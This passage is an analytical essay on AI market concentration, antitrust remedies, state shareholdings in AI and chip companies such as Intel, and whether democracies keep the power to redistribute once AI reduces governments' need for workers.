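| Publicly owned computing | Researchers and small companies would have another supplier | Dependence on the same chipmakers |

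Merger control has already kept two parts of the chip business apart. In 2022 Nvidia dropped its planned purchase of Arm, which designs the basic architecture of many processors, after the FTC sued to stop it. But a company can get many of the benefits of a merger without one. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid the start-up about $650 million, largely to license its models.

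Narechania and Sitaraman think structural separation would be especially useful between the cloud and the layers above it. They are less certain about separating chips from the cloud, because a company may be able to design better chips if it also runs the computers that use them. A strict ban on combining the two layers could also have protected Nvidia from one of its strongest challengers, Google's own AI chips.

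Access duties are a milder alternative, and they can also make separation work better. When the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s, the newly independent local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. *Essential Platforms* proposes reviving an older doctrine under which courts made railways share bridges and tunnels that competitors could not operate without. For AI, similar duties could require cloud companies to charge rival developers the same prices as their own teams, or make it easier to switch between models.

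Governments have also begun to plan publicly funded computing. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build several very large AI data centres with private partners, and California set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists a nationalised supply of computing power as a last resort. A smaller public cloud could help a university or start-up that Amazon or Google had turned away, but only a very large one could affect the price of AI across the economy.

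### Cases and rules in 2025 and 2026

American courts have so far been reluctant to order break-ups. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Instead, he banned exclusive contracts, including those for the Gemini app, ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, and later limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

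Google's advertising business looks more like Khan's railways, because Google runs an exchange for online ads and also sells tools to the buyers and sellers who use it. In April 2025 a second judge found that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets, and the Justice Department asked her to order the sale of the exchange. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business that September.

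In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, because Meta now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed. The ruling came 13 years after the Instagram deal, which shows how hard it can be to undo a merger once the market has changed. An authority that lets an AI merger through may not have a realistic chance to undo it later.

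The European Union relies more on rules set in advance. Its Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above competitors'. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should also count as gatekeepers. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants access to Android features that Gemini uses. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers, and will ban them from charging for it from January 2027. These measures make it easier to compete with the largest companies, but none separates a cloud company from its models.

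### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more. If C is the cost of supplying a given quantity, this means

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for everyone who wants it. One company can serve the market for $6 billion. Two companies that each train a model and serve half the customers need $7 billion.

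Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion a year to run its models, and more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those numbers, the market is large enough to support several companies, each training its own model.

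Goldstein and Salib also argue that trailing companies can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. They think user data now gives leading companies little advantage, because models improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers design.

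The argument is convincing for older models but less so for the most advanced ones. DeepSeek's $5 million figure excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, but then both figures understate what it costs to compete at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib also set aside chips and cloud computing, but dozens of companies could offer good models and still depend on a few suppliers of computing power.

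Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now. They think temporary profits reward companies for inventing better models, and that utility-style regulation would be a disaster because nobody, including regulators, can predict which research will succeed. They also doubt that state-run AI companies would do well in an industry that already has plenty of private investment. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action yet because the large platforms compete with each other across several layers of the industry. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* likewise finds no lasting market power so far. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that by the time such power is obvious, the companies may have enough political influence to block regulation.

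### Scale and the national lead

Dividing companies can eliminate advantages of scale. AT&T's monopoly income helped pay for Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor. When US regulators restricted telephone companies' data-processing businesses in the 1970s, they acknowledged that letting the companies use spare capacity for this work might lower costs, but decided that the risk of abuse mattered more.

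American opponents also fear that break-ups would help China. That risk depends on what is being separated. Splitting one AI laboratory in two would divide its researchers and chips, while separating a cloud company from its AI laboratory would leave each team intact. The laboratory might still lose cheap computing and steady funding, though it could rent computers and raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic has done.

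Narechania and Sitaraman think concentration is itself a security risk, since one disaster or war could stop most production of advanced chips. Two common defences of large AI companies, that a break-up would destroy their lead and that the market will stay competitive, are also in some tension. If competitors can match a leading model within months, there is little lasting lead to destroy, while a lead that would last for years weakens the case that the market will stay competitive.

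### Who gains when prices fall

Competition can lower prices without returning any income to workers. Suppose 100 businesses could use an AI system that does a clerk's job and costs $20,000 a year to run, including a normal return for its owner. No business would buy it at $100,000 a year, and each $1,000 cut in the price brings in one more buyer. A monopolist earns the most by charging $60,000, while competition pushes the price down to $20,000.

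| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Businesses that buy | 40 | 80 |
| AI owners' rent | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Buyers' gain | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Total gain | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the system is worth to them and what they pay. Competition moves $1.6 million from the AI company's owners to the buyers and creates another $0.8 million by letting more businesses use the system. But the buyers are businesses, so the money goes first to a different group of owners. If those businesses also face strong competition, they have to lower their prices, and the gain reaches consumers, with the largest savings going to those who spend the most.

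The clerks may do worse. If each system replaces one clerk, competition doubles the job losses from 40 to 80. Cheaper AI could also create work elsewhere, but that isn't guaranteed. Competition also removes $1.6 million of rent that the state could have taxed to support the clerks, so the state would have to tax the businesses or their customers instead. Because the total gain is larger, a government could make everyone better off, but only if it combined competition policy with redistribution.

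Dividing firms does more to spread power. If one AI supplier cuts off a newspaper, the newspaper can go to another, and no single supplier can threaten to shut down the government's computers. Even this benefit depends on the suppliers not sharing the same few owners.

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which competition has worked very well. World output is $672 trillion, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep 1 percent, or $100 billion, as profit. Wealth inequality might be lower than it is today, though they concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, could take the gains instead. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also describe where the gains from automation will go as a hard question. A windfall clause that applied to profits above 0.1 percent of world output would collect nothing from the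 four companies, because each one's profit would be only about 0.015 percent. Yet about 6 percent of the world's spending would still pass through them, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to be "immensely powerful."

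## The case against making the state an owner

The US government already taxes AI companies, regulates them and buys their products. Limited-government critics argue that if it also owned a large part of them, it would combine powers that ought to check each other. A private company can challenge a rule in court, turn down a government contract or pay for a newspaper that attacks the president. It is less likely to do so if the government chooses its directors. These critics share Friedman's view that private wealth checks the state. Having voters choose the officials in charge doesn't reassure them, because elected majorities can abuse power too.

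President Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, warned in June 2026 that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, Lichtenberg reported. Sacks feared that the United States would beat China in the AI race only to end up with Chinese-style social control. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, predicts in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the Sanders bill would politicise the technology industry and deter innovation.

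The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traces the same worry to the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 was supposed to build up a large reserve from payroll taxes, and policymakers debated whether to invest it in private companies. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security, feared that such a fund would give Washington too much power over business, and many New Dealers shared his concern. Congress kept the reserve in Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build a large one.

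Hoover concludes that a public AI fund would depend more on who managed it than on how it got its money. Somebody has to vote the shares, and politicians will want those votes to serve aims other than returns. A government facing a war or recession will also want to spend the fund. Hoover adds that AI, unlike Norway's oil, loses value if people stop inventing. But the 1930s debate shows only what people feared, since Congress never let the reserve buy shares.

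### What AI already adds to state power

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI is removing practical limits on the presidency, even without public ownership. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes four ways in which AI could expand what a president can do:

- AI-enabled attacks could create a permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
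- Automated surveillance could let agencies enforce every law against everyone. They now have to choose their cases because they lack staff.
- The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen. The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech.
- Secret military systems could act before Congress hears about them, for reasons that even their operators can't explain.

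AI could also increase the president's control over the government itself. One person can't supervise nearly 3 million federal employees, and officials can delay orders or quietly resist them. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's wishes, and supply a presidential position on issues the president has never considered, such as wetlands permits. In 2025 the cost-cutting office DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. That task is much simpler than running an agency, and most of Rozenshtein's other examples are hypothetical. But he thinks that existing AI, or AI only a few years away, would be enough to give the president this kind of control.

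A private supplier can sometimes refuse to help the government. Anthropic pressed for limits on military use of its models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*. If the government had chosen half of Anthropic's directors, the dispute might never have become public. Refusal doesn't always work, though. Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can download it.

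States and AI companies can also strengthen each other without exchanging shares. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) shows this with cases from several countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, censors its models' answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and Chinese government services and surveillance systems use its technology. In the United States, Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The paper doesn't measure how much power either side gained, and it covers mainly 2023 to 2025. Still, its cases suggest that barring the state from owning shares would not by itself keep government and business apart.

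### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in the American chipmaker Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the company would receive $8.87 billion, most of it in grants it had already won, and in return would issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department. The shares amounted to about 10 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47 each.

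The government must vote with Intel's board, except on matters such as a breach of the agreement or a proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. Intel described the stake as "passive ownership", with no board seat and no right to inside information. But the agreement gives the government influence over one major decision. If, within five years, Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At Intel's share price in early November 2026, the purchase would gain the government about $8.7 billion at other shareholders' expense.

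Intel had little freedom to refuse. Earlier that August, Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive to the company, but the directors approved a deal two days later. A shareholder who is suing the board and the department calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

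The government later went well beyond passive ownership. Tan met Commerce officials in Washington about once a month and regularly briefed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by phone on Intel's customers and progress, according to 中财网's *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫"手段尽出* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Intel's finance chief briefed another Commerce official every quarter.

The administration also helped Intel find customers. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production Came After White House* (2026) reports that Apple's plan to have Intel make some of its chips followed White House pressure during talks on chip tariffs. Those talks took place around the time of the share deal, so ownership may not have caused the pressure. The administration wanted more chips made in America anyway, and Intel's technology was improving. After the deal, though, the government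 also stood to profit from finding Intel customers.

The shares rose enormously and then lost more than half their value, as these figures from Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, show:

| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in August 2025 | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| Record close on 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61 billion |
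| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |

The stake was still worth 2.75 times what the government had paid, so it was a good investment up to that point. But a profit doesn't settle the objection about power, and it gives politicians a reason to repeat the deal elsewhere.

Nvidia's case shows how much influence a president can have over a company without casting a shareholder's vote. In November 2026, Nvidia's board rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return as chief executive, a job he had lost during a national-security scandal. Days later, it reinstated him after Trump pressed the board to do so. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia said its directors had relied on assurances from senior officials that Huang posed no security risk, although investigations were still open (Mollman,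 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

### What ownership would change

Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. Suppose a safety rule would cut the value of AI companies worth $14 trillion by 10 percent. A state with a 5 percent stake would lose $70 billion. With the 50 percent stake that Sanders proposes, it would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment to each American would fall from $1,029 to $926. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that a government with such a stake would want to clear away regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable.

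A tax on profits creates a similar conflict, since the state collects less when profits fall. But tax revenue falls gradually and the loss is hard to trace to a single rule, whereas a share price can drop on the day a regulator announces a rule.

Research on American utilities suggests that regulators are more lenient with publicly owned facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke environmental and drinking-water laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. Regulators protecting their own investments can't explain the whole difference, because many of the public facilities belonged to cities or other local bodies while a different level of government enforced the law. Regulators may find it awkward to punish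 other public officials.

Shareholding could also make it harder for a government to let a company fail, because officials would have to explain the state's losses on its shares. Governments sometimes rescue companies even without that pressure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60 percent and lost about $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

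A rescue doesn't have to involve public money. Intel's foundry business lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, and a large order from Apple would help keep it running. If Intel's chips turned out to be worse or more expensive than a rival's, Apple and its customers would bear the loss, which would never appear in the federal budget. Intel is at risk too. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that being the government's favourite helps only while things go well, because politicians have little patience.

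With enough voting shares, a president could do formally what Trump did informally at Nvidia. A senator might want a data centre in their home state, and a president might want a chatbot to give friendlier answers about the administration. Supporters of the Sanders bill can reply that private owners also use companies for political ends, and that voters can't remove them. That reply is fair as long as voters can remove the government. If officials gained influence over the AI systems that people use to follow politics, voters would find it harder to judge and replace those officials.

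Companies might also offer shares to win goodwill. If OpenAI gave away the 5 percent that Altman has floated, its other shareholders would keep 95 percent and break even if the company's value rose by about 5.3 percent, or $45 billion at its March valuation. Prospect suggests that Altman might find 5 percent a bargain if it secured a ban on Chinese competitors' models or protection from regulation. Schneier on Security likewise suggests that AI billionaires expect to get back more than a dollar in favourable policy for every dollar they give up.

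Nobody has shown that OpenAI struck such a bargain. At Intel the government made the demand, and its lawyer told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Once a government accepts shares from companies it regulates, outsiders will struggle to tell a bribe from a payment under threat. Smaller competitors with little to offer may lose out either way.

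### Keeping politicians away from the shares

Designers of public funds have several ways to reduce these dangers. The most unusual comes from the American economist John Roemer, whose *A Future for Socialism* (1994) proposes giving every adult coupons that can buy company shares but can't be sold for money.

| Design | Danger it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Political use of votes | Public control over the company |
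| Trustees outside the executive | Orders from the president | Direct control by elected leaders |
| A wide index of companies | Favouring a few AI companies | Much of the gain if those companies pull ahead |
| Individual accounts | One public body controlling all the shares | A united public voice |
| Roemer's coupons | Rich people buying up everyone's shares | The freedom to turn shares into cash |

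Non-voting shares give the public income but leave control with the other shareholders. The arrangement at Intel even strengthens the board. If the government holds 10 of every 100 shares and always votes with the board, opponents need more than 50 of the other 90, or about 56 percent. If the government's shares had no votes, opponents would need just over half of those 90. Under either rule, the state still has an interest in a high share price and can still pressure the company in other ways.

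Independent trustees can keep some public control without giving it to the president. Hoover's model is the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which manages more than C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and the board, not ministers, appoints managers and sets investment policy. The money is legally separate from the government's budget, and changing the governing law requires broad agreement among the federal government and the provinces. American states can't veto acts of Congress, so Congress could rewrite a fund's rules with an ordinary law. In cases such as *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court has also weakened Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president, so presidentially appointed trustees might not stay independent.

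The United States already has a large fund with a government board and restrictions on voting its shares, the Thrift Savings Plan. It holds about $1 trillion in retirement savings for federal employees and members of the armed forces. Much of the money is in index funds, which buy shares across a whole market. Federal law forbids the plan's board and other government agencies to vote the shares, so private managers do it. Politics still affected the plan's investments in 2020, when the board postponed a switch to an international index that included Chinese companies after the Trump administration objected.

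The state would face less conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them if its fund held a broad index of companies. Suppose a new rule moves $1.4 trillion of value from AI companies to the businesses that buy AI. A fund that owned half the shares in AI companies would lose $700 billion, while one that owned half the shares in every company would lose nothing. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, has proposed a fund that would give each American a share in a mix of stocks, bonds and real estate, according to Fortune (2024). The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager calls investing even more in AI alone a bad bet.

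The wider fund would offer less insurance if AI companies took most of the economy's gains. A $7 trillion fund with a fifth of its money in AI companies would gain $1.4 trillion if those companies doubled in value and everything else stayed flat. A fund of the same size invested only in AI would gain $7 trillion. An index fund with voting rights would also give its managers some influence over every large company, which should worry supporters of limited government more than voting rights in only a few companies.

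Individual accounts avoid a single public shareholder, but they don't guarantee that citizens will control companies. American individual investors vote only about 30 percent of the shares they hold directly, and fund managers usually vote the shares people hold through mutual funds. The state would also keep some influence by setting rules on what the accounts may buy. Accounts therefore protect citizens better against a government that wants to direct companies than against powerful executives.

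Roemer's coupons are meant to keep ownership equal permanently. Each adult would receive the same number of coupons and use them to buy shares in mutual funds, which would buy shares in companies. People could switch between funds and collect dividends, but they could not sell their shares for cash, and the shares would return to the state when they died. The ban on cash sales would prevent poor people from selling their shares to rich people, the way many Russians sold their vouchers in the 1990s.

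Roemer thought equal ownership would change politics as well as income. Suppose releasing a risky AI model would add $34 billion to profits and do $200 of harm to each of 340 million people. With equal ownership, each person would gain $100 and lose $200, so most would oppose the release. Someone who owned 10 percent of the company would gain $3.4 billion and lose $200. Roemer argued that such owners have good reason to spend money weakening laws against harmful but profitable activities, and that spreading profits equally would remove much of this pressure.

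Under Roemer's plan, companies could not raise money by selling shares for cash, so he relied on public banks to finance and supervise them. He wanted rules to protect the banks from political interference. But training AI models requires enormous investment, so whoever appointed the bankers could influence which companies could build new data centres.

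## The case that democracies will lose the power to redistribute

A tax, a public fund or a corporate break-up works only if a government is willing to impose it on some of the richest people in the country and keep it in place for decades. Pessimists think governments have been willing to do this largely because they needed their citizens. If AI ends that need, even a well-designed scheme may fail, because nobody in power will have a strong reason to keep it.

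### What governments need from people

People keep a state working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state's need for people may matter even more, and that this is easy to miss because every society so far has had it. A government funded by taxes on workers benefits when they are healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers who will fight, and clerks, judges and police officers, who can delay or refuse orders. Dictators also depend on people, including their guards. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper credits this dependence with much of the growth of public schooling and political rights.

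AI could remove each of these needs without a coup or a constitutional change. Tax revenue would come from AI companies, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would do the work of police and soldiers. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems when deciding which laws to pass and even when interpreting existing ones. The government would then risk less by ignoring voters than it does now.

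Redistribution could further weaken citizens' control over the government. The state now depends on its citizens for money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lived on public payments, the government would have economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. It could, for example, threaten to stop paying protesters. A law guaranteeing equal payments would make that threat harder to carry out, provided the law was enforced.

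*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people make them money and can affect their hold on power. Even if parents always want human teachers, for example, a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments.

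Ordinary politics could also erode democracies' power to redistribute. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy passes laws that increase inequality. The rich gain influence, corruption spreads, and discontented voters turn to populists. The total effect depends on the strength of this feedback. Suppose that each 10-point rise in some measure of inequality causes another 5 points through politics. Those 5 cause 2.5 more, and so on, with the total rise approaching 20 points. If each 10 points caused 11 more, inequality would keep growing. Bell and Korinek make a good case for the direction of the effect, but predicting whether inequality would level off also requires knowing how strong the feedback is. The loop can also run the other way, with stronger democratic institutions reducing inequality.

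### When a revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a formal theory of this kind of leverage to explain why elites in Europe and Latin America gave up power. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, distinguishes *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which comes from a group's ability to use force. People without a vote can still have *de facto* power.

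Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, a set of MIT lecture notes, derives the condition under which their force matters. A rich elite governs and receives a share θ of all income, so everyone else shares 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's productive capacity. The rebels then divide the remaining 1 − μ and the elite get nothing. Revolt therefore pays if

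1 − μ > 1 − θ, which means θ > μ.

The number of poor people doesn't matter, because the same people divide the income in both cases. How much they care about the future doesn't matter either, because both outcomes last forever. If θ is no larger than μ, the elite can keep everything without fear.

Consider again the village where one person owns the machines, and suppose that the owner also runs the council and nobody else can vote. AI could change the balance in opposite directions:

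| Situation | Owner's share (θ) | Share that a revolt destroys (μ) | Villagers' share if they accept things | Villagers' share if they revolt | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent | No |
| AI replaces workers | 90 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | Yes |
| AI also guards the machines | 90 percent | 95 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | No |

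If AI only raises the owner's share, the villagers gain leverage because they have much less to lose. If taxes wasted nothing and the villagers' threat never went away, the owner would have to hand over at least θ − μ, or 40 percent of the village's income, every year. Automated security reverses this, because armed drones could make the fighting far more destructive, or the owner could disable the machines remotely. In either case, the villagers would do better to accept their 10 percent.

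Security could also work by making revolts fail, which Acemoglu's simple model leaves out. If a revolt succeeds with probability p and failed rebels get nothing, revolt is worthwhile only when p × (1 − μ) is greater than 1 − θ. With the owner's share θ at 90 percent and μ at 50 percent, the chance of success has to be above 20 percent. With the owner's share at 99 percent, it only has to be above 2 percent. Extreme inequality by itself therefore strengthens the threat of revolt, so the pessimists' argument also requires AI to make revolt nearly hopeless.

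The arithmetic includes only income. Rebels also risk prison and death, and people who live well on a tenth of an enormous output may not want to fight for half of it.

### Why elites gave votes instead of money

In the full model, citizens can organise a revolt only in some years, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that people give up less by taking part in unrest during a recession. Once the opportunity to revolt passes, the elite have no reason to keep redistributing.

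Suppose that revolt is possible one year in ten, and that villagers count next year's income as worth 96 percent of this year's. When revolt is possible, a promise of payment only in such years is worth 13.6 percent as much to them as a promise of the same payment every year. Even if the owner agreed to share everything equally in those years, the villagers would have the equivalent of about 22 percent of the village's income, compared with the 50 percent they could get by revolting. Acemoglu shows that the elite can credibly promise somewhat more, up to a limit, if breaking a promise would bring a revolt later.

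Giving people the vote solves the problem because it turns a temporary ability to revolt into a lasting right to set taxes. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, likewise describes the welfare state as a way to make a promise hard to withdraw. It also cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend voting rights when the threat of revolution rose.

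That evidence supports the theory without ruling out others. Acemoglu's lectures mention one in which elites widened the vote to reduce costly political favours, and another in which they did so as part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. The first motive doesn't depend on anyone's labour, but the second theory would make AI more worrying, since owners who need no skilled workers would lose that motive too.

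### Paying people off or holding them down

Elites can also respond to a threat with force. If the owner of the machines receives 60 percent of the village's income, and a revolt would destroy half of that income and leave the villagers the rest, the owner must give them 10 percent of the village's income to prevent a revolt. That is a sixth of the owner's income. If the owner receives 90 percent, preventing a revolt takes 40 percent of the village's income, or 44 percent of the owner's. An owner who could suppress the villagers for a quarter of the owner's income would pay them in the first case and repress them in the second. For this reason, Acemoglu concludes that democracy is most likely to emerge when inequality is neither very low nor very high.

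Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) apply this reasoning to automation in *Automation and Repression*. In their model, each worker makes an uncertain guess about the regime's strength and joins a revolt only if enough others seem likely to join. A state that represents the owners of capital can discourage revolt by funding public services that rebels would lose, or it can repress. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while the spending needed to prevent revolt grows as automation widens the gap between owners and workers. As capital accumulates, the state therefore eventually turns to repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

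This result is bad news for redistribution even if AI raises θ and leaves μ unchanged. The villagers' threat becomes more credible, but the owner has more reason to answer it with guards. In the model, repression has a fixed cost because it requires trained soldiers who are willing to act against citizens. Machines that could do this work without such willingness could make repression even cheaper.

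Their result still depends on which side the state takes, and states responded differently in the historical cases they mention. When Mexican miners feared that machines would displace them, the state used force. The US authorities found new ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. But the American miners could cut off the country's fuel, a kind of power that workers would lose if machines could dig the coal.

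### Lessons from oil states

Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest real example of states that don't depend on taxing workers. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes bring in 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country, while oil brings in about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for signs that other countries are starting to rely on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue.

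Oil doesn't always leave citizens poor. Irwin and colleagues use the oil comparison to argue for their token tax. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote a more careful comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

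Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the danger each ruler faced. Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s and built a welfare state to win people over. The president of Equatorial Guinea faced less pressure and kept the oil money within a small circle. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, because similar oil income led to very different policies depending on the threat. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would still push rulers to redistribute under advanced AI, since a government with good enough surveillance could spot a rebellion before it began.

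Researchers separately dispute whether oil makes countries autocratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But those countries may have been autocratic before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using records back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen then found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil endangers democracy mainly when rulers collect the profits directly.

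Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy at the time did not. Oil seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. This is only partly reassuring for countries that are democracies when advanced AI arrives, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they expect the oil to run out, which gives them a reason to develop their people's skills. Neither would be true of a state that lived on very advanced AI.

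Some Gulf states come closer, because foreigners without political rights do most of the private-sector work. Kuwaiti citizens receive free health care and often a secure government job. They had an elected parliament that could block the government until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Their benefits continued, which shows that a state can keep providing benefits to citizens after taking away much of their say in government.

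### Do votes still count without wages?

Arbel and colleagues respond to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that votes don't depend on wages, so people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI, and tax and redistribute the income it generates. Pensioners, for example, can't strike, and most pay less in tax than they receive, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Whether democracies redistribute more than other governments is an empirical question, but the pensioners show that people can defend a large transfer without supplying labour.

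Pensioners can use votes and courts to protect their income without working, but they do so in a society where other people work. Their children pay taxes, and human officials count the ballots and carry out court orders. A judge who orders the government to pay a pension cannot enforce the order alone. It takes effect because officials obey it, and because a minister who told them not to would risk resignations, strikes and perhaps prosecution. If AI systems that obeyed only the minister replaced those officials, the judge would have the same legal power but much less practical power. Losing wages would therefore weaken votes and courts less than losing the independent officials who carry out the results.

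Rich people can also use money to counter votes. Another model in Acemoglu's lectures gives citizens an advantage in a democracy but lets a small elite spend money to gain influence. If five owners would need to spend an extra $50 million a year in total to cancel out that advantage, then in the model each spends an extra $10 million, and they get their way as often as they did under a dictatorship. The owners spend more when they have more to gain, and they win more often when there are fewer of them, because each then keeps a larger share of the gain. AI could both increase what owners stand to gain and reduce their number.

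The cancellation is complete only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as elsewhere. If democratic rules make it buy less, citizens win more often. This is a good argument for public campaign funding and for limits on moving between government and industry jobs. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) recommends both. It also counts against the view that such rules achieve little while ownership stays concentrated. In some versions of the model, a permanent democracy is also possible.

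AI could weaken voters' power by making persuasion cheaper, even if nobody interferes with elections. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can pay to change people's opinions. As persuasion gets cheaper, a single elite has more reason to keep the public divided, because a nearly even split is easy to tip when the elite's aims change. If two elites compete, cheaper persuasion may make the public more or less divided. The paper doesn't show that AI has already had this effect, and it leaves out the wider damage that polarisation does. But it shows why voting gives people less power when one group has much better tools for shaping what they want.

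### Would Norway's institutions be enough?

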